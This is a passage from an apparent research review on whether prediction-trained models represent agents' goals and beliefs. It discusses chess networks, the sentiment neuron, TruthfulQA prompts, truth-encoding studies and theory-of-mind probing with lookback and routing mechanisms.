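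Sandmann and colleagues found the same bias on a larger scale, collecting 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer already favoured the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but its later layers had shifted towards safer play. Steering it to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

This resembles the result for Maia-2, because in both cases the activations contain information that supports a better move than the one the network chooses. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. So Leela was failing to predict the agent it was trained on, while Maia-2 predicts blunders because the people it was trained on make them. Finding that a network encodes a fact but doesn't use it doesn't tell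 us whether the network is predicting an agent's mistake or making its own.

Look-ahead may not require training on search records. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to draw only its own next move on a picture of a chessboard. Probes could predict the opponent's reply and the follow-up better from the model's activations than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. However, the model was solving puzzles, where the quality of a move depends on what comes after it.

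For models trained on human games, the evidence of look-ahead is weaker. Maia-3 uses deeper layers at higher ratings, which Litman notes parallels the finding that better human players plan further ahead. But when he compared checkmates in one, two and three moves, the shift to deeper layers was about the same for all of them, so it doesn't seem to come from looking further ahead.

### How much this says about goals

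Karvonen's result is the most relevant one here, although skill isn't a goal. His models learned to estimate a hidden property of the player from a record of behaviour alone, and to use that estimate. Training should also push a model to estimate a player's immediate plan, but probably less strongly, because skill stays roughly constant and every move provides evidence about it, whereas a plan to attack the king may last five moves and then be dropped.

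Hidden cards have more to do with an agent's beliefs than with its goals, and the poker study does not yet show that a model infers either from betting.

Leela shows that a network can represent a sequence of future moves and use it to choose the current move, which is part of what representing a plan would involve. But Leela represents a sequence that a strong search would choose. A human's plan may be poor, so looking for the best continuation in a model of human moves could miss it. Researchers could instead probe for the move the person went on to play, in positions where it differs from the engine's choice.

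Even a successful probe might only show that the model can guess two typical human moves in a row. A stricter test would compare games that reach the same position through different sequences of moves. If a model predicts different next moves for two such games, the difference must come from the history, since the board is identical. Researchers could then patch activations from one game into the other and check whether the predicted moves change over several turns in a way that fits one player's plan. They would still have to rule out differences in skill and style, for example by using games between the same two players.

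Some chess players have an aim other than winning the game, such as someone who needs only a draw to win a match. A model that represented this aim should predict that they will trade pieces and avoid risks even when a sharper move is objectively better. But such players are rare, and a predictor that treated them as cautious people trying to win would lose very little accuracy.

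## What text models represent about an author's aims and views

Writers differ in what they want far more than chess players do, so inferring goals should help a model more when it predicts text than when it predicts chess moves. Andreas claims that language models partly infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these inferences shape the text they generate next. Both claims rest on a simple account of writing, in which someone with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words.

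Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but predicting the rest of the text well still requires guessing what else its author would believe. When a model generates text, each word it samples narrows down who could be writing, rather than the author being fixed in advance. Later words then have to fit the remaining possibilities.

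### Three kinds of encyclopedia author

Andreas tested the idea on the imaginary encyclopedia, whose authors believe one set of propositions (type A), a different set (type B) or both. Each of these three groups wrote roughly a third of the 10,000 documents, and each document listed ten propositions that its author believed. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict the documents without information about who wrote them.

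Of the documents the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with a type-A author, 33% with a type-B author, and the rest only with an author who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type of new documents with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from type-A documents, the network produced type-A text 89% of the time, and otherwise text that fitted an author who believed both sets.

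The 98% is probably about as high as the score could go. Suppose each token is a whole proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw the first five propositions from only one of them with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and so look like a type-A or type-B author. Since a third of authors believe both sets, even a perfect observer would misjudge about 2% of documents.

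So the network kept nearly all the evidence about the text's authors. However, a classifier that only counted the propositions from each set would do equally well, and Andreas doesn't report results from an untrained network for comparison. The steering result is better evidence, because it shows that the network's predictions depend on this part of its state.

The experiment covers authors' views but not their aims. All the authors have the same aim, which is to list what they believe, so there are no differences in aims for the network to learn. Andreas acknowledges that real authors write to achieve something, and that their beliefs are too complicated to list.

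### The sentiment neuron

Andreas cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence from real text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it to predict each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and never gave it the star ratings.

The team then fitted simple classifiers to the network's units and noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit separated positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews, most of the reviews had the matching sentiment, though those from the negative setting sometimes contained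 praise.

Sentiment is easy to detect from the wording of a review. A conventional classifier that used only sequences of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same data, but it needed labelled reviews to learn which words were favourable. The network learned to represent almost the same information in one number just by predicting the next byte, and that number influenced the text it generated.

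Andreas counts sentiment as a low-level communicative intention, the intention to express a certain attitude to the product, but it seems closer to an opinion or a tone of voice. A delighted customer and a friend of the seller might write the same glowing review, one to help other buyers and the other to increase sales. The sentiment unit would presumably have the same value for both. The unit's value also changes with the local sentiment within a review, whereas someone who lists a product's faults before recommending it has the same intention throughout.

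More recent work on sentiment and emotion mostly uses post-trained models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Probes using only eight directions associated with emotions classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random ones did. The models may hold the same information elsewhere, but this causal result is much weaker than the one from 2017.

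### Prompts for truthful answers

Andreas's evidence about desires comes from *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested several language models on them, including the largest version of GPT-3, which was then a base model.

The default prompt contains six ordinary trivia questions with answers. In the "helpful" prompt, a Professor Smith is told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contains three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist.

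Andreas reports that roughly 38% of answers were truthful with the default prompt, 58% with the helpful one, and under 20% with the harmful one. Lin and colleagues' figure for the default prompt is 20.4%, which makes the improvement look larger. But they count "I have no comment" as truthful, so they also recorded how many answers were informative. The table gives percentages for the largest GPT-3.

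| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

Almost all of the improvement came from answers that were true but uninformative, which rose from 2.2% to 36.7%. GPT-3 may simply have followed the instruction to decline to comment. It gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative with no prompt than it did as Professor Smith. The default score is also artificially low, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right with the default prompt.

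The harmful prompt gives no instructions, and most of the test questions have nothing to do with its three examples. With this prompt, GPT-3's answers were as informative as with the default prompt, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. This drop would be expected if the model had inferred what sort of person was answering, but also if a credulous style of writing makes credulous answers more likely, with no separate representation of the person.

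Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it represents an author's aims and views, because any competent predictor's answers depend on its prompt. They would need to find a feature that distinguishes a professor's prompt from a conspiracy theorist's and patch it from one prompt into the other.

A low score doesn't show that a model fails to encode the truth, either, because a better predictor of human writing can be more likely to repeat a superstition. Within a family of models, the largest generally gave the fewest true answers. When asked about the broken mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better.

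### Reliable and unreliable sources

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group together authors who tend to write true things, and use this shared "persona" to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and probed its activations before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful better than chance, with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right). But the researchers say the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

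Their other experiment used small transformers trained only to predict equations in an invented arithmetic. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. If these were addition and subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. Each equation began with a symbol for its author. In one dataset, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and another nearly always used the false ones. In a second dataset, each author was reliable for a different set of operators.

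Joshi and colleagues then tested the models on additional authors, whose equations for one operator they had left out of the training data. The model trained on the first dataset predicted that an author who was reliable about the other operators would be reliable about this one too. The model trained on the second generalised inconsistently, and predicted that the most reliable author would get the missing operator wrong. So a predictor may learn a general variable for reliability only if reliable authors in its training data have something in common.

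Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the final layer, whichever kind of author the equation came from. Their accuracy was 92 to 100% for true answers and 79 to 96% for false ones, compared with 24 to 48% for answers to an unrelated operation. The model seems to compute both answers and output the one that fits the author, much as Maia-2 encodes a threat even when it predicts that a weak player will overlook it. But a symbol identified the author in this experiment, so the model didn't have to infer from the text who was writing.

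Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the author symbols. Each of their training sequences made two statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill's nationality is British. With probability $\rho$ both statements were correct, and otherwise each had a random ending. If there are many possible endings, inferring which kind of sequence this is reduces the penalty on the second ending by

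$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The reduction is largest, at 0.69, when half of the sequences are true. It is only 0.056 when 99% are true, but the network still learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. It memorised the correct facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. A linear probe could separate true and false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and at around the same time the network became less confident of the correct second ending after a false first statement.

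The team also worked out how a simple network can do this. The network compares the ending in the text with the one it has memorised. If they match, the two partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The network then rescales all its vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains, including its prediction for the second ending. Its prediction is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

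Learning this could help models predict real text. In a collection of news articles, only 2.1% of the events with a definite status had not happened, but pairs of these events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the base model Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language someone speaks. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Putting two false sentences before a question, instead of true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely. Steering the model from the average "false" activations towards the average "true" ones tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

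This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict can represent how reliable a text has been and use this to predict what comes next, but not that it represents why the text is unreliable. Someone who wants to deceive the reader can write the same false sentence as someone who is mistaken and wants to inform them. The simple network can make its predictions by checking statements against memorised facts, without representing a writer.

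### Opinions and personas in base models

Two studies from 2026 compare base models with their post-trained versions. In the first, *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish tweets by Democratic and Republican members of the US Congress. Strengthening or removing the direction the probe found changed the political stance of the text the model generated.

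Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, then gave the same 84 prompts to the base version, which often continued a sentence as a supporter would. Given the opening words "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as a member of the civil liberties group, using "we", while the post-trained version described the group from outside. Tam also steered both versions with features from a sparse autoencoder. The base version called federal diversity programmes a good idea without steering, but "a joke" when steered with a feature for attacks on President Biden. The post-trained version stayed neutral.

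The base model's unsteered continuations are good examples of text that fits a particular kind of author, but the evidence from the model's internals is weaker. Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained version, and warns that the base model's probe scores can't be read as measures of partisanship. The steering experiment used 12 prompts, and its main evidence is a handful of example texts. Steering with a feature for progressive advocacy made little difference to some of these texts, because the base model was already writing in favour.

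In the earlier study, steering along the whole partisan direction changed what the post-trained model wrote. Tam's conclusion that post-training disconnects political representations from the text a model writes is therefore too strong. Steering with single features moved activations only about an eighth as far along that direction, so it may have been too weak to overcome the training.

The second study, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), found that representations of characters differ mainly in how much they resemble an AI assistant. To test whether post-training had created this arrangement, the researchers took answers that the post-trained Gemma 2 27B had written while playing up to 275 roles and ran them through the base version. The main differences between roles were nearly identical in the two models. However, the base model was processing finished text, and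 different roles, such as a pirate and a consultant, write in different styles, which could explain much of the match.

Lu and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the same axis and had them complete the sentence "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. Steered towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. So the base models already had a direction that affects the kind of person speaking. The job completions come close to being about aims, but a job is still a role, and a therapist may mainly want to help patients or to pay the rent.

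### Separating an author's aim from everything else

Authors' opinions and personas are clues to their goals. Someone's party affiliation helps predict which laws they want, and a consultant usually wants to solve the client's problem. But a model could use these clues to predict text without representing the goals.

A cleaner experiment would hold the author's opinions and role constant and vary only the aim. For example, two customers might write to a manufacturer about the same faulty phone. Both are angry and describe the fault accurately, but one wants a refund and the other wants the company to warn other buyers. Researchers could probe a base model just before the request in each letter, then patch activations from one letter into the other to see whether the predicted request changes.

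They would also need baselines for how much can be inferred from the wording alone. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of authorship, uses classifiers that receive only short sequences of characters or words, or simple statistics such as sentence length. It also uses a probe on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them.

### Why models lose track of the author

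Andreas claims only that language models represent "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions that help with particular tasks. In one sample from text-davinci-002, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them as a child. No author with a coherent set of beliefs would write this. According to Andreas, such errors can occur because the model fails to infer the author's state, or because it infers the state but fails to use it.

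Andreas suggests several causes. The training data doesn't label the hidden variables, so a model may learn the wrong ones. Adding even a few documents with notes on their authors' beliefs and goals might help. Models in 2022 could also process only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to contain everything that matters about a person. And a network with a fixed number of layers can't do the open-ended search that planning sometimes requires. A model can write out intermediate steps instead, but these take up space that could have held information about the author.

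Length is much less of a problem now, since leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Reasoning models also routinely write many intermediate steps before they answer. But as Tam notes, developers train these models by rewarding outcomes they can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The models' better planning is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone teaches a model.

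The same difficulty affects later scores on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues report that several newer models became more truthful with size, at least among the largest versions. Anthropic had trained one of these models to answer as if it had been given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions were again less truthful than smaller ones. DeepMind's Gopher also became more truthful with size, but DeepMind had changed the mix of authors in its training data by filtering more heavily for high-quality scientific sources.

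## What text models represent about characters' beliefs

Behaviour is evidence about an agent's goal only in combination with the agent's beliefs. Suppose a customer orders a cappuccino with oat milk and the barista, Noor, makes it using a pitcher of almond milk. If Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, she is doing what a conscientious barista would do. If she knows it contains almond milk, she is probably careless or has some reason to ignore the order.

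Suppose 95% of baristas care about getting orders right (the numbers here are made up). If Noor is mistaken about the milk, any barista in her position would pour it, so an observer should still be 95% confident that she cares. Now suppose she knows what is in the pitcher, and that baristas who care would pour it anyway 2% of the time, while those who don't care would do so 50% of the time. The probability that she cares falls to 0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 43%. A language model also needs to distinguish these two cases to predict what Noor says when the customer complains.

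The chess experiments did not settle whether a predictor represents what a player has noticed. This question is easier to study with stories, because a writer can specify what each character sees.

### One story with two sets of labels

Noor is a character in BigToM, a collection of stories that Gandhi and colleagues generated from templates in 2023. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The second version is a false-belief task, like the maze task used to test ToMnet, because Noor still believes the pitcher holds oat milk.

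To probe a model, researchers follow the story with a statement about the pitcher. They label each pair of story and statement for whether the statement matches Noor's belief and, separately, for whether it is true.

| Version of the story | Statement | Noor believes it | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
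| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

The label for Noor's belief is harder to predict than the label for the truth. The pitcher ends up with almond milk in both versions, so a probe for the truth only has to detect whether the statement names the later of the two milks. Noor's belief depends on both what the statement says and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts the label. A linear probe given the two facts separately would stay at chance, so one that succeeds must be reading a combination of them that the network has already computed. It can't be reading the truth label, because that agrees with Noor's belief in only half of the cases.

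### Beliefs in attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave such pairs of stories and statements to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head, a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the protagonist's belief no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy on held-out examples.

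Mistral has about a thousand attention heads, so a few would beat chance by luck. But the heads that did best on this task also tended to do well on related ones, such as inferring a belief from an action, and probes on those heads found similar directions across tasks. These directions were most sensitive to the relevant words: those describing what the protagonist wanted and first did, what then changed in the world, and whether the protagonist saw the change.

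Mistral rarely used this information. When asked what the protagonist believed, it was right 95% of the time if the belief was true and 33% if it was false. Zhu and colleagues steered the best heads in several directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and in the last column a story counts as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
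|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "the protagonist believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "it is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, "the protagonist believes it and it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, "the protagonist believes it and it is not true" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for the protagonist's belief had no useful effect by itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about reality may have masked it. The direction that worked best represents a false belief, so adding it might make the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whatever they saw. The drop in accuracy on true beliefs fits this explanation, although invalidly formatted answers caused some of the drop. Such a bias can't easily explain Mistral's result, because the share of stories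 it got right in both versions nearly doubled. For DeepSeek, that share hardly changed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, reported belief-sensitive attention heads in models that process video as well as text. Their videos showed two agents on a grid with three rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards could distinguish correct from incorrect examples. However, an example could be incorrect because it gave the wrong agent's perspective or stated the wrong belief, so a successful probe did not necessarily detect beliefs.

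### The lookback mechanism

Probes can locate information about a belief, but they don't show how a model computes its answer. Prakash and colleagues worked out this computation in detail for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. When asked what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla.

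The model finds the answer using a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It makes two copies of a label, leaving one next to information that might be useful later and carrying the other forward to the position where it will need that information. An attention head then matches the copies. The later position produces a query vector $q$, every earlier position produces a key vector $k$, and the head takes most of its information from positions where $q \cdot k$ is large. Matching labels make $q \cdot k$ large, so the head retrieves the information stored beside the earlier copy.

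For a question about Carla and the cup, the process has these steps:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink. The labels for Carla and the cup are active at those words in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, together with the label "second drink". The experiments locate these in layers 33 to 38.
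3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels reach the final position by layer 34. They match the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. The final position holds "second drink" from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, this label matches its copy at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

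Prakash and colleagues tested each step with interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. The answer "beer" described earlier came from one of these pairs. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink. The other story presented the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its answer, "tea", came first. When the researchers copied the final-position activations from the other story into the model's run on the original, between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the original story's first drink, because it had received the label "first drink" without the word "tea". After layer 56, the same intervention produced the other story's answer, here "tea", in all 80 cases.

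To test the labels on the characters and containers, the researchers had to hold the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label would have changed together and still matched. With those activations fixed, changing the labels made the model give the other drink.

A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" triggers a further lookback. The researchers took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and replaced some of the model's activations with those from a story in which he can. Replacing activations at the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing them at the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they replaced activations in both places, as one would expect if each place held one copy of a label. This lookback may retrieve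 the label of the character Bob observes, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to establish whether it does.

No character in these stories has a false belief, because the drinks never change and Bob either knows what the cup contains or has no idea. The experiments therefore show how the model separates knowledge from ignorance, which is easier than tracking two conflicting answers about the same cup. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, where characters do have false beliefs.

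### Belief and reality in the same slot

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies direct conflicts between a character's belief and reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Most of its evidence comes from base models of the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. Without worked examples, these models tended to repeat the last colour mentioned, so the researchers gave them a few and randomised the order of the sentences.

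They used the method of Geiger and colleagues to find a small part of the activations that controls the answer. When they copied this part from a story with another colour, the model gave that colour. A part they had trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95% of its usual effect, depending on the model. The model therefore seems to store believed and real colours in much the same way, in what Steele and colleagues call a value slot.

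The model distinguishes belief from reality at the end of the question, where a separate component, the router, selects whether to report the believed colour or the real one. Copying the router from a statement of belief about a different object in a third colour made the model switch, in every case, from the real colour of Anna's cup to the colour Anna believed it to be. The model never gave the third colour, so the router must carry something like "report the belief" and not a colour. Another component switched the answer to the real colour in the same way, and neither component had much of the other's effect.

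Trained interventions can exploit pathways that a network doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed each component from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random components had almost no effect. These results are much better evidence than the copying experiments alone that the model uses the routers.

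In a post-trained version of Qwen, a linear probe at the colour word also perfectly distinguished colours from the clause about belief from colours in the clause about reality, which is unsurprising because the clauses are worded differently. But the value slot at that word had nearly the same effect on both kinds of question, so a researcher relying on the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

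Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. In a story that requires inference, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. In base models, a component trained on one kind of belief had 74 to 97% of its usual effect when used to control the other. Changing whom Carol saw changed the inferred belief about 99% of the time, while adding a sentence about visibility rarely affected a stated belief. Steele and colleagues think the lookback fills the slot when a belief has to be inferred, though they did not locate that process themselves.

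The stories followed only a few templates, the main interventions used only 72 to 96 test items, and nearly all the answers were colours. One control for the router also failed on the Qwen models, which the researchers attributed to the copied activations being slightly unnatural in their new setting.

### Tracking minds or keeping track of text

Much of this machinery is general rather than specific to minds. The ordering labels record positions in a text, and a model could use the same lookbacks to answer "What is in the cup that Carla filled?" Prakash and colleagues regard the lookback as a general mechanism for reasoning about a context. Steele and colleagues cite their companion paper, in which the same arrangement of slot and router handles fiction, counterfactuals and different times. A model might therefore process "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it processes "in the painting,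 the cup is blue".

But a mechanism can represent beliefs even if the model also uses it for other things. It matters more whether the model's record of a character's beliefs changes when it should. The experiments with visibility are encouraging because the belief the model attributes to a character depends on what that character saw.

In all of these experiments, though, the text explicitly states who saw whom. A model could succeed with the rule "if Carol sees Anna do something, copy the result to Carol". This rule would fail if Carol overheard Anna from the next room, found wet blue paint on a brush, or saw the cup last year and has forgotten. Researchers could check whether the same slot holds the right value in such stories. For recovering goals, it wouldn't matter much if the model used the same mechanism for paintings, but it would matter if its attributions were right only when the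 text stated who saw what.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Irrelevant changes to a prompt should not affect what a model represents about Noor. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, tested whether they do, using BigToM stories and 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the end of each statement, then changed the prompts in four ways.

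Stating the protagonist's initial belief made the probes for the protagonist's belief more accurate. Adding ten random tokens before the belief statement being tested, or adding an irrelevant statement from another story, generally made them less accurate. Accuracy also fell when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. This last result is hard to interpret because the paper's explanation wrongly describes Noor as believing the milk is almond milk after missing the swap. If the labels contain the same error, the drop in accuracy would mean little.

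Probes for the truth of the statement stayed at around 95% or above. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent reality robustly but other people's beliefs only in a brittle way. Part of the contrast may come from the labels, since detecting which of two milks a story mentions later is much easier than working out what Noor believes. Probes on even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 95% on the truth, and such a small model probably didn't follow the stories well.

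Probes that the researchers trained on randomly shuffled labels scored at chance, but this control doesn't rule out the possibility that the original probes detect a feature that merely accompanies the belief. The prompt variations test this better, and the probes did not do well on them.

Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by steering them with a vector, the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers. In the post-trained Llama-2-13B, this raised the share of stories answered correctly in both versions from 47% to 91%, so most of the information needed must already have been available to the model. But such a vector may push the model towards correct answers in general. It also improved results on control stories in which nothing in the world changed, which fits that explanation.

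### Base and post-trained models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a test that suits base models, because it only requires them to continue a text. David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or in front of him. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places:

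$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}$$

The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he was there. Across 192 passages, 14 of the 41 open-weight models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Post-training made no reliable difference, and both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 13B were among the best.

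The wording of the last sentence also mattered. After "David thinks the wine is in the", models were more likely to give the old location than after "David looks for the wine in the", even if he had watched Marta move it. People showed this bias about as strongly as the typical model did. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false, which a model can learn from word statistics. So some correct answers to false-belief questions may come from the verb rather than from anything the story says about David. What David knew affected people's answers more than any model's.

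*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) complicates the result on post-training. It reports that OLMo 2 and Pythia models exceed chance on false-belief tasks only if they are large enough, and only late in pretraining. Post-training then helped most when the character had a false belief and the sentence did not use a verb like "thinks". An average over all kinds of passage could easily hide this improvement.

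Results vary widely across other comparisons of base and post-trained models. In the table, the Llama-2 figures are the percentage of BigToM stories for which the model answered both versions correctly. The Qwen figures are for questions about beliefs about beliefs. For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes it is.

| Model | Source | Base | Post-trained |
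|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Bortoletto and colleagues | 44 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B | Bortoletto and colleagues | 35 | 47 |
| Llama-2-70B | Bortoletto and colleagues | 78 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steele and colleagues | 9 | 94 |

The base Qwen scored 9%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing between the two colours, because it nearly always gave the real colour. A few worked examples barely helped. But when Steele and colleagues gave it a prompt that walked through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, it answered almost perfectly. The base model could apparently work out the nested belief but didn't do so unless prompted to. Steele and colleagues also found that, for simpler beliefs, the value slot was essentially the same before and after post-training.

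The probes of Bortoletto and colleagues suggest a larger change. They were up to 29 percentage points more accurate on the small post-trained models than on the base versions, although the gap almost vanished at 70 billion parameters. The gap might partly arise because the researchers probed the models at the end of a statement, before anyone had asked a question. A base model would gain little from comparing the statement with Noor's belief at that point, whereas a model trained to answer questions might make that comparison in advance. Probing base models just before a sentence that depends on Noor's belief would test this.

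On balance, next-token training seems to teach larger models to represent characters' simple beliefs and use them. The best evidence is the work on routing, which used base models. The detailed account of lookbacks comes from post-trained models, so it is weaker evidence about what models learn from prediction alone.

### Reasoning models

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now match people on many tests of this kind, but that simple changes to the format can still make them fail. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several reasoning models, including GPT-5, psychological tests and newly written variations, and found that these models were consistently more robust to changes in the prompt. De Haan and colleagues think the models have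 become more reliable at finding the right answer and have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. This would fit the result for the base Qwen, which needed only a prompt that spelled out the steps. But some of the reasoning models' ability may come from the rewards used in their training and not from prediction.

Language models can also make the opposite mistake to Mistral's and treat a character who knows the truth as mistaken. Van Duijn and colleagues report that this sometimes happens when a story resembles a classic false-belief test. Either mistake would distort an inference about goals. A model that represents Noor as knowing about the almond milk will attribute her error to carelessness, and one that represents her as unaware of the swap will attribute it to ignorance even if she watched it happen.

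## How represented goals and beliefs combine into plans and predicted actions

A model could correctly represent that Noor wants to serve oat milk and thinks the pitcher contains it, but still fail to predict that she will pour from the pitcher, because the model doesn't connect her belief with her desire.

### From beliefs to actions in stories

BigToM tests this connection with two further tasks. In the forward-action task, the model reads what Noor wants and whether she saw the swap, and has to choose what she will do next. In the backward-belief task, it reads what she did and has to choose what she believes. Writing $o$ for what she observed, $d$ for her desire, $b$ for her belief and $a$ for her action, the ideal answers are

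$$P(a \mid o, d) = \sum_b P(b \mid o)\, P(a \mid b, d)$$

$$P(b \mid a, d) \propto P(a \mid b, d) \sum_o P(b \mid o)\, P(o)$$

Zhu and colleagues print the forward-action formula without the factor $P(b \mid o)$, which would give every possible belief the same weight.

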